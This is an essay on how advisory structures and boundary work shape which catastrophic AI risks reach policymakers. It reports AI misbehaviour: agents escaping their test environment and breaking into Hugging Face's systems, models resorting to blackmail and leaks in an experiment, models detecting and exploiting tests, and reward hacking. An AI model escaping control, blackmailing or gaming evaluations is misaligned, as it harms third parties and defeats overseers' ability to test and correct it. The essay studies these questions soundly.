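# How academic advisory structures shape which AI risks reach policymakers

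## What advisers are asked to convey, and what counts as distortion

Ministers and legislators seldom read research on artificial intelligence themselves. They learn about its dangers mostly from advisers: a chief scientific adviser inside the government, an office that assesses science and technology for parliament, or a university centre that writes for policymakers and briefs them in person. These advisers rely on large scientific panels that review the evidence for many governments at once. An advisory structure consists of who appoints and pays the adviser, and who reads, checks and publishes the advice. That structure affects which claims reach policymakers and how much they change on the way.

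The claims at issue concern catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. These claims are hard to convey accurately because well-informed people's estimates of the danger range from roughly zero to near certainty, and because a slightly distorted version usually still sounds responsible.

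### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse claims are about people who use AI to do damage they otherwise couldn't, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covers both. It is the second edition of a standing review of the evidence that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker than demonstrating one, so an adviser who writes that AI can help novices build bioweapons overstates the finding. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, as companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools.

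The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are automating too. Active loss of control happens when the AI system itself undermines control, either because someone built it that way or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. An "AI takeover" is the extreme form of active loss of control.

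### Why experts dispute them

No AI system has killed people en masse or permanently escaped human control, so no one can calculate the frequency of such catastrophes from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Estimates rest on arguments about how one could happen, and on smaller incidents that may or may not be early versions of one.

The most discussed of these events was in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

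The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Testing had also become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

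Companies hold much of the information advisers would most like to see. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed only days later that its own models were responsible. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that agents had first broken loose inside OpenAI in May. (So8res is Nate Soares, the book's co-author.) All three writers are campaigners with a case to make, but if their date is right, about two months passed before outsiders heard anything, and the first public statement came from Hugging Face, the victim. Governments can also withhold information. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but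 chose not to publish it.

### The range of informed opinion in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, later ran the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would fail. When pressed on how high the risk was, he said "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and lower but still exceptionally high if governments slow it down.

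A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk in the coming year alone. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put it closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than he is, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of human extinction through AI between one in five and one in three, with no date attached. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An adviser who listed all these estimates in one table would be comparing a takeover with extinction, and a three-year period with a ten-year one.

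Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, takes the opposite view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the July agents did exactly what people had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning, also blamed bad engineering in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), and he disputed the reasoning behind the alarm. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that science has worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can copy it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would improve explosively. Jordan finds none of those steps credible.

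Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, expects superintelligence eventually and thinks AI is already doing harm. But he does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will soon, and he complains that nobody has explained in any detail how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive to killing everyone.

Much of this quarrel is about how to interpret facts that both sides accept. The UN panel drew two lessons from July: OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. LeCun accepts the first lesson and rejects the second. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, go further and argue that the panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary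 legal liability. Williams (2026) takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, pointing out that each claim about superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. An adviser who sorts experts into believers and sceptics will leave out those who accept the direction but doubt the speed.

### From a finding to a public statement

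A claim of this sort typically passes through five steps: a research finding, a judgement by experts who weigh it with other findings, an adviser's summary, a briefing for a minister or committee, and a public statement. The claim that AI systems might evade human control went through all five in Britain between January 2025 and January 2026.

In a laboratory experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models harmless business goals inside an invented company and put them under stress, and the models resorted to blackmail, leaks and disobedience. The first *International AI Safety Report* judged that some systems had "rudimentary versions of some oversight undermining capabilities". The House of Lords Library cited both in a short briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026. The briefing also used a 2023 paper from the Government Office for Science, the chief scientific adviser's department,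 and an explainer from parliament's own technology office, so it drew on three kinds of adviser. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that many experts take the risk seriously and that it "warrants close attention". Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, gave a public speech about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

The steps happened in a different order. McCallum spoke in October 2025, his speech prompted Lord Fairfax to submit the question for debate, and the question prompted the briefing. The report that supplied the expert judgement predated the published finding. Claims circulate, and the next adviser may have to explain a politician's phrase.

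The Library did most of this well. Its researchers told peers that the blackmail took place in a hypothetical company, and that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Their weakest claim is the most reassuring one, that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control. That claim is the finding of one panel, since it is based only on the January 2025 report and its October 2025 update. After July 2026, the claim also needed a date. Narayan's sentence is accurate but of little use to a reader, because it gives no odds and does not mention that other experts think the worry is baseless. Fairfax's question kept McCallum's "potential" and "may" but dropped his remarks that he was choosing his words carefully and was not forecasting film plots.

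### Four tests for distortion

Advice is distorted when, between the expert and the policymaker, a claim is added or dropped, or there is a change in how strongly it is stated, how much disagreement is shown, or which conditions are attached. Suppose an adviser asks twelve specialists how likely it is that AI will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack within five years if developers keep their present safeguards. Nine put the chance at about one in ten, two put it near zero, and one puts it above one half.

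- *Inclusion*: did the claim get through? The adviser writes to the minister about jobs, copyright and bias, and leaves out the attack as too speculative.
- *Strength*: did the claim keep its confidence? The adviser mentions "a theoretical possibility" of an attack, and the minister files one in ten next to asteroid strikes.
- *Spread*: did the shape of the disagreement survive? The adviser writes that experts agree on one in ten. The number is right, and three of the twelve have vanished.
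- *Conditions*: did the assumptions stay attached? The adviser reports a one-in-ten chance of an attack within five years and omits the safeguards, so the minister never learns that changing them might change the odds.

Three of these four failures could either understate or overstate a risk, and both distortions matter equally. Because of the evidence dilemma, a minister is badly served by advice that leads them to underrate a real danger or overrate an unfounded one. Understatement is harder to catch, though, because critics can challenge an alarming claim but have nothing to correct when an adviser leaves a claim out. Advisers often leave claims out because they judge that the claims don't count as science, which sociologists call boundary work. The spread of expert views is difficult to convey for a different reason, since even expert surveys and formal methods of combining estimates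 can hide a split.

The four tests measure how faithfully an adviser conveys the specialists' views, so an adviser can pass all of them while relaying a claim that later proves false. An adviser who thinks the specialists are wrong can also tell the minister so without distortion, provided the minister can distinguish the adviser's view from theirs.

Press coverage of Christiano shows how small changes can distort a claim. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted his "high risk" sentence intact but left out his definition of takeover and the coin flip, so readers had to guess what "high" meant. Wells gave an otherwise careful report the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us", which overstated Christiano's claim and left out his conditions. He had said that an AI accident was the likeliest way for most people in the room to die, but the likeliest of many causes can still be well short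 of probable. His coin flip was about takeover, in which he thought many deaths reasonably likely, and was conditional on development at full speed.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, has a milder fault. It presents the board member's "more like 10% than 1%", a choice between orders of magnitude, as a point estimate. The article itself quotes him accurately.

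Coverage of the UN panel's release followed much the same pattern. The panel's members wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) stayed close to that wording, while The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) broadened the claim to AI safety as a whole. Even Xinhua's report, though accurate line by line, left out the panel's statement that it was not predicting severe loss of control.

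### The three designs and the panels behind them

A chief scientific adviser is a senior scientist whom the executive appoints and pays to advise ministers. Ministers and officials are the main readers of this advice, some of which never becomes public, and colleagues inside government do most of the reviewing.

A parliamentary technology office, such as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in the UK or OPECST in France, answers to legislators, and parliament staffs and funds it. Members and committees are its first readers. Outside specialists usually comment on its work, most of which it publishes.

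A university policy lab is a research centre with staff appointed by the university and funding from the university, research grants, foundations and sometimes companies. It writes for any interested policymaker, and review of its work ranges from full academic peer review to a colleague's quick look before a briefing.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity, and no UN body reviews or approves their findings. Tucker and colleagues nonetheless list the panel's opacity among their complaints. For the *International AI Safety Report*, more than 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers. These advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the text. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the outside reviewers. The senior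 advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who, with Sayash Kapoor, has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. Part of the secretariat was based in the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a minister who hears the same warning from both is hearing it from related sources.

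## Boundary work: how advisers separate science from politics

An adviser can usually leave AI takeover out of a briefing on the grounds that it isn't science yet, without arguing that the fear is mistaken. Ministers listen to advisers because advisers speak for science, so whoever decides what counts as science also decides much of what ministers hear. Sociologists and philosophers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly in medicine and environmental regulation, where separating science from politics was hard even though the evidence was far better than it is for AI catastrophe.

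### Expansion, expulsion and autonomy

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in front of the public and politicians, and what they gain by doing so. He called this practice boundary work. Philosophers had long looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does, such as Karl Popper's requirement that evidence could in principle refute a theory. Gieryn set that search aside and observed that people sort science from non-science every day without a definition. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, for example, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists and no psychics. He found scientists using boundary work for three purposes.

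*Expansion* means claiming territory that another profession holds. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and school places for science, and both the Church and the engineers stood in his way. He described science as practical and empirical when contrasting it with the Church, but as theoretical, and a form of high culture that needed no practical use, when contrasting it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, since science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall emphasized whichever quality set it apart from the rival he was addressing.

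*Protection of autonomy* means keeping outsiders from controlling or blaming scientists. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict open publication because it feared that Soviet weapons makers were benefiting from American research. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that universities did basic research, and that the leaks came from equipment sales and espionage. Yet the panel also reminded legislators that basic research was the foundation of American technology.

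*Expulsion* means casting out a rival who also claims to be a scientist. Gieryn, who called it monopolization in 1983 and expulsion in his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, uses the example of phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, much of the public saw phrenology's champion, George Combe, as a scientist, and the anatomists of the city's medical school tried to end that reputation. They pointed to his religious and political ambitions, complained that his theories were too vague to test, and accused him of courting popular opinion instead of experts. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments on Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, and found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton challenged him to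 name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the anatomists had already declared their contempt and couldn't judge fairly, and he told his audiences to look at skulls for themselves.

The university denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists as scientists.

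Phrenology was wrong, but an outsider with a correct theory could have met the same charges. So identifying boundary work in a sentence about AI doesn't show whether the excluded claim is true. It only gives a reason to ask who excluded it and on what grounds.

### Advice as negotiation

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientific committees that advise the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. These committees deal in what she called regulatory science, which experts produce to a deadline for an agency that has to decide even though data are missing and methods are unsettled. Data alone can't determine how many tumours in rats make a chemical too dangerous for people. In Jasanoff's account, committee members and officials negotiate an answer and then call it science, which shields it from attack.

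She didn't regard this as corruption. In a 2001 article whose opening STS Infrastructures reproduces, the political scientist David Guston drew the lesson that advisers and officials who blur the boundary between science and politics can make better policy than those who enforce it.

Guston coined the term "boundary organisation" for bodies that do this negotiating as their regular work, and he set out a test for them. To qualify, a body must give both sides a reason to make and use things that each can put to its own purposes, involve people from both sides along with professional mediators, and answer separately to science and to politics. His examples include the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to meeting the test, because governments nominated advisers who commented on the text while the scientists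 kept control of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is further from meeting it. The institute belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so it is much more closely tied to politics than to science.

Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that different groups share but understand differently, and a phrase can be one. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats "AI safety" this way. A minister, a company and a campaigner can all support AI safety while one means reliable products and another means preventing extinction. The shared phrase keeps them talking to each other, but a briefing on "AI safety" may omit catastrophic risks without anyone having to decide to leave them out.

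In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues asked what makes decision makers use expert information. They studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They argued, there and more briefly in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), that users have to find information salient (relevant to a choice they face), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that considered their concerns). If any of the three is too low, strength in the others doesn't help. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, was largely ignored by its intended readers because it didn't address the questions they had.

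Improving one quality of scientific advice often weakens another. Involving officials in the drafting makes advice more relevant, but critics may then think politics has influenced it. Isolating the scientists reduces that suspicion but makes the advice less relevant. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) concluded that research programmes need several forms of boundary work, each with its own kind of support.

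All of this measures whether people use advice, and people can use advice that is wrong. Cash and colleagues note that credibility is hard to establish where experts disagree, because opponents of an assessment will cite the disagreement against it. Advisers who want to be believed therefore have a motive to hide disagreement. That motive is strong for AI catastrophe, where expert opinion varies so widely, and advice could score well on all three qualities because it left out the dissenters.

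In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles an adviser can take. Suppose a minister is considering licences for the most powerful AI models. A pure scientist publishes research on how models behave and leaves the minister to find it. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how often testers got past a model's safeguards. An issue advocate argues for or against licensing. An honest broker compares licensing with liability law, compulsory audits and doing nothing, and explains what each would achieve if the pessimists are right and what its drawbacks would be if they are wrong.

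Pielke thought the roles of pure scientist and arbiter suit cases where people share a goal and the facts are fairly clear, as when a tornado is approaching a town. Where values conflict and uncertainty is high, as is clearly true of AI catastrophe, he thought advisers had to choose between advocacy and brokering. He worried most about the stealth advocate, who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. Boundary work makes stealth advocacy possible because it lets advisers present a policy preference as a scientific finding.

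### Evidence, speculation and science fiction

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, quotes the AI minister, Narayan, as saying the report "puts evidence, not speculation, at the heart of how we think about AI". Leung said, "Our job is to cut through speculation with rigorous science."

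All three of Gieryn's moves appear here. The first is expansion, as government testers claim authority over a debate in which philosophers, forecasters and campaigners had been prominent. The second is expulsion. The release uses "speculation" to exclude rivals, as "pseudo-science" was once used, but it names no speculators, so nobody in particular can object. The third is the protection of autonomy. The release states that the report makes no policy recommendations, predicts nothing and does not assess real-world risks today, which protects the institute from blame for whatever ministers do next. Unlike in Gieryn's cases, a politician made the most forceful claim, and scientists aren't the only people who gain from a boundary around science.

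The institute found that models' success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules grew from minutes to several hours between model generations. If "evidence" means measurements in controlled tests, it excludes takeover forecasts, however good or bad the reasoning behind them, because a claim about the next five years cannot be a test result. The release does mention early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, and adds that no model in the tests behaved harmfully or spontaneously. It cautioned against reading this as a statement about risk, and seven months later OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

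The release also applies its rule against speculation to disasters but not to benefits. It promises that AI will bring growth, new jobs and "national renewal", and offers no test results for any of them.

"Science fiction" is a harsher label. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-directs the institute, told governments that "we should lead with science, not science fiction". The *Financial Times* article she was recalling warned against utopian as well as apocalyptic scenarios, which makes her more even-handed than the British release. Still, a scenario's resemblance to a film isn't evidence of how likely it is. The label mostly makes people warier of speaking, as the MI5 chief's disclaimer about film plots showed.

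Other critics attack their opponents' motives, as the Edinburgh anatomists did with Combe's religion. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and agreed to call for more research. He argues that the AI industry escapes regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. A company's interest in avoiding regulation is a good reason not to count its warning as independent evidence, but a poor reason to drop the claim, which is much older than the industry. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could come to dominate people.

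On the opposite side, some writers treat the danger as established and its doubters as uninformed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to survive and gain resources. The paper describes the field's results as "well-backed" and suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with them than from real disagreement. Combe made a similar complaint about the anatomists. Respondents who knew the concepts worried more, but that could be because worried people read the literature.

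There is also reason to doubt the description "well-backed". In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and Navaie is proposing a code of practice to fix the problem. Still, even at the upper end of the statistical margin, fewer than three in ten papers would have had independent checks.

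Both camps also try to decide who may speak. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the complaint that many safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the risk, and the reply that computer scientists are not automatically experts on safety. Some sceptics want a practical programmer to judge the risk, much as Hamilton wanted a practical anatomist.

An adviser can pass on the reasoning behind a sceptical position instead of a label such as "science fiction", which gives a minister nothing to weigh. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs sceptical positions as explicit arguments, including that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and that people would have chances to intervene before a disaster. A minister can weigh the second argument and ask what those chances would be.

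### Who belongs to the field

The borders of AI safety are contested partly because it did not begin as a university discipline. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines far more capable than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into five technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. This tactic, which resembled Tyndall's, made a philosophical subject look like laboratory science and brought it into machine learning.

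In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community sustains itself by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that people drawn together by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), longtermism and the study of existential risk now form one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach policymakers by several routes.

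Ten specialists who read the same forums, took the same career advice and learned to forecast from one another do not count as ten independent experts. But epidemiologists share a culture too, and where a belief came from doesn't show whether it is true. The study did not test the community's claims.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, show how a funder dealt with the same uncertainty. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. He wrote that he knew little about AI and that few of the people who should know more than he did endorsed MIRI's mission. By 2015 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran, had reversed its position after informal conversations with worried researchers and investors. Karnofsky explained that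 no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky may have been right in 2016, but his reasoning can justify almost any choice of authority. If the question belongs to no field, a funder can trust the outsiders who have thought about it longest, and a sceptic can decide that nobody is an expert. Universities weren't neutral judges either. A computer science professor told the researchers that he would lose his funding if he spent more time on AI safety, then a fringe subject. The scarcity of academic support that Karnofsky took as evidence in 2011 was partly a result of where academia had drawn its boundaries. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how worried researchers then built their own institutions, leaving behind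 some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

A definition can also change where the boundary falls. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. That would include work on bias and privacy, which many safety researchers treat as outside their field. The wider definition is fairer, but it could make catastrophic risks easier to overlook, since an adviser could summarise "AI safety" thoroughly without mentioning them.

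Calling a scientist a "spokesperson" can place them on the political side of the line. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the hidden assumptions behind claims of existential risk, introduces Yoshua Bengio as both a computer scientist and an "influential X-risk and AI safety spokesperson". Few people would call Yann LeCun, who plays down these risks, a spokesperson for his view.

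### Can advisers leave the weighing to others?

Suppose an adviser renounces labels and wants only to report the facts. A line of philosophers holds that even this adviser has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version, now known as the argument from inductive risk:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
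2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one may be wrong.
3. To accept a hypothesis is therefore to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is a question of value.

Scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work when they decide how much evidence to require. Rudner argued that we should require far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The AI companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, without proof that their models were dangerous, similarly reasoned that missing a real danger would be worse than building unnecessary safeguards.

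Navaie turns the fourth premise into the rule that the worse and less reversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence a safety claim needs. Narayan's "evidence, not speculation" also sets a high bar, but in effect it applies to claims of danger. Both standards sound like plain rigour, but they guard against opposite mistakes, so an adviser who adopts either has already taken a view on whether false alarms or missed disasters are worse.

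Heather Douglas revived the argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she contends that values cannot be kept out of scientific reasoning entirely. Her best-known example is a dioxin study in which pathologists examined the same rat liver slides at different times and disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying the doubtful slides leniently or strictly had different consequences for public health. The July 2026 incident posed a similar problem, because the UN panel and LeCun put the same behaviour in different categories, and their conclusions depended mostly on that choice. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence, so hoping that AI is safe is no reason to believe it is.

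Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who must decide weigh the consequences. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake would have different consequences in each. On this view, an adviser would estimate the chance of an attack, and a minister would weigh the damage it would do against the cost of preventing it. If safeguards would cost £1 billion and would certainly prevent an attack that would do £50 billion of damage, then on expected cost alone they are worth buying if the chance of the attack exceeds 2%.

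Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that announcing a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, so the same argument applies. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument and rebuilds it for advisers. She argues that advisers have to express their uncertainty in a form that others can use for a public decision, and that they can't do this without making value judgements.

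Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well when experts roughly agree on the probability, but it breaks down when they don't. Nine of the twelve specialists in the previous section put the chance at one in ten. If the safeguards cost £5.5 billion instead, they would be worth buying only if the chance exceeded 11%. The minister should hold off based on the median estimate of 10%, but should buy based on the average, which is at least 11.6% because one specialist put the chance above one half. An adviser who gives the minister a single figure has made the decision by choosing how to combine the estimates.

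Gregor Betz, who defended value-free advice in a 2013 paper, offers a stronger reply. He advises scientists to hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, by giving a range, stating conditions or admitting ignorance. For example, an adviser could report that nine of the twelve specialists consulted said about one in ten, assuming present safeguards, while two said near zero and one said above one half. That report is true whichever specialist is right. Error is so unlikely that the adviser doesn't need to weigh its consequences, and the minister learns how much the specialists disagree.

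The problem with Betz's reply is that hedging makes a claim safer by making it less informative. An adviser can hedge until the claim tells the minister almost nothing, as in Narayan's line that many experts take the risk seriously. To decide where to stop hedging, the adviser has to judge what is important for the minister to know.

The adviser also has to choose the twelve experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from more than 270 experts, including risk managers at large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and professors. A different mix of experts could have produced different numbers, and if Karnofsky was right that no field owns the subject, there is no neutral list. So the value judgement that Betz removes from the probability returns in the choice of experts, which is also boundary work. Advisers can't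 avoid that choice, but they can publish the list, explain whom they left out, and show how the spread changes when those people are included.

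## The case for a chief scientific adviser inside government

In Britain, the government chief scientific adviser helps choose which experts ministers hear from. Dame Angela McLean has held the post since 2023, and her office has since written three long papers on advanced AI, so readers can follow how one adviser's account of catastrophe changed along with the technology. Supporters of the post think an insider can bring ministers uncertain claims that nobody outside government could, while critics think an insider will eventually adjust those claims to suit the government.

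### Access, convening and trust

Sir Peter Gluckman (2018), in *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making*, argued for having a science adviser inside government while he was chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister. He had found that many scientists think policy moves through an orderly cycle, which he called "a total myth". Lobbyists, officials, legislators and voters all try to influence a decision at the same time, and a government that has no acceptable option when it needs one usually moves on to another subject, so a good report that arrives a month late may change nothing. Gluckman could talk to the prime minister or any minister on any day, so he heard questions while the answers could still affect decisions, and he could see which answers a government might act on.

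In 2016, New Zealand was facing a large bill for new prison cells, so the finance minister, Bill English, asked the science advisers to study how people get into and out of prison (Gluckman, 2018, *Science advice, public policy and the post-truth dynamic*). A university could have studied the same question, but English would probably have had less reason to wait for its answer.

An adviser inside government can also word questions to other scientists so that the replies are useful. Gluckman complained that too many national academy reports go unread because the academy never checked whether the government wanted an answer, or misjudged what kind of answer it could use.

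For catastrophic AI risk, trust is probably the most important part of the case. Gluckman served three prime ministers, from both the centre right and the centre left. He thought the most important thing an adviser can tell a government is often "We do not know", but that asking for more research doesn't help people who have to decide. A trusted adviser can admit ignorance and still be useful by explaining what each option would risk if the pessimists turned out to be right.

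Gluckman borrows Pielke's idea of the honest broker and prefers not to make recommendations. His honest broker reports the consensus and explains any step beyond it. This is harder on questions without a consensus, such as AI takeover. There, the adviser has to decide how much evidence is enough, which Gluckman calls the most important value judgement within science. He concedes that insiders are less independent than academics, and that academies are often better at long reports on complex issues. He thinks neither insiders nor academies work well alone.

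### How the British post works

Harold Wilson appointed the first cross-government adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966. According to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*, the adviser is usually a leading scientist from outside government and reports to the prime minister and the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service. No statute defines the role, unlike the chief medical officer's, so the adviser's influence depends on invitations and on the power to bring people together.

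The government's chief scientific adviser has considerable power. Most ministries have their own chief scientific adviser, and the network meets every week. In an emergency the government's adviser and the chief medical officer chair SAGE, a group of scientists that gives COBR, the government's crisis committee, a single coordinated account of the evidence. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 David King, who then held the post, met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks and took the lead in explaining the response to the media. The adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE meeting about an emerging risk before COBR has met, which suits AI because scientists can assess the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

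The adviser also contributes to the National Risk Register, which lists reasonable worst cases that have at least a one in 20,000 chance of happening in the UK within five years.

When an emergency concerns national security, though, as after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the adviser has to rely on a smaller group of experts with security clearance. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, would very likely count as such an emergency. The adviser might then lose touch with the academics who disagree most about AI.

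Most of the written work comes from the Government Office for Science, a semi-autonomous office that the adviser heads. It advises ministers and studies longer-term questions. It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also houses the AI Security Institute and promotes the AI industry.

### The lesson of mad cow disease

British advisers have a particular reason to be careful about uncertainty. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle from the 1980s, while ministers kept assuring the public that beef was safe. It turned out that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) put the number of dead and dying at over 80, most of them young.

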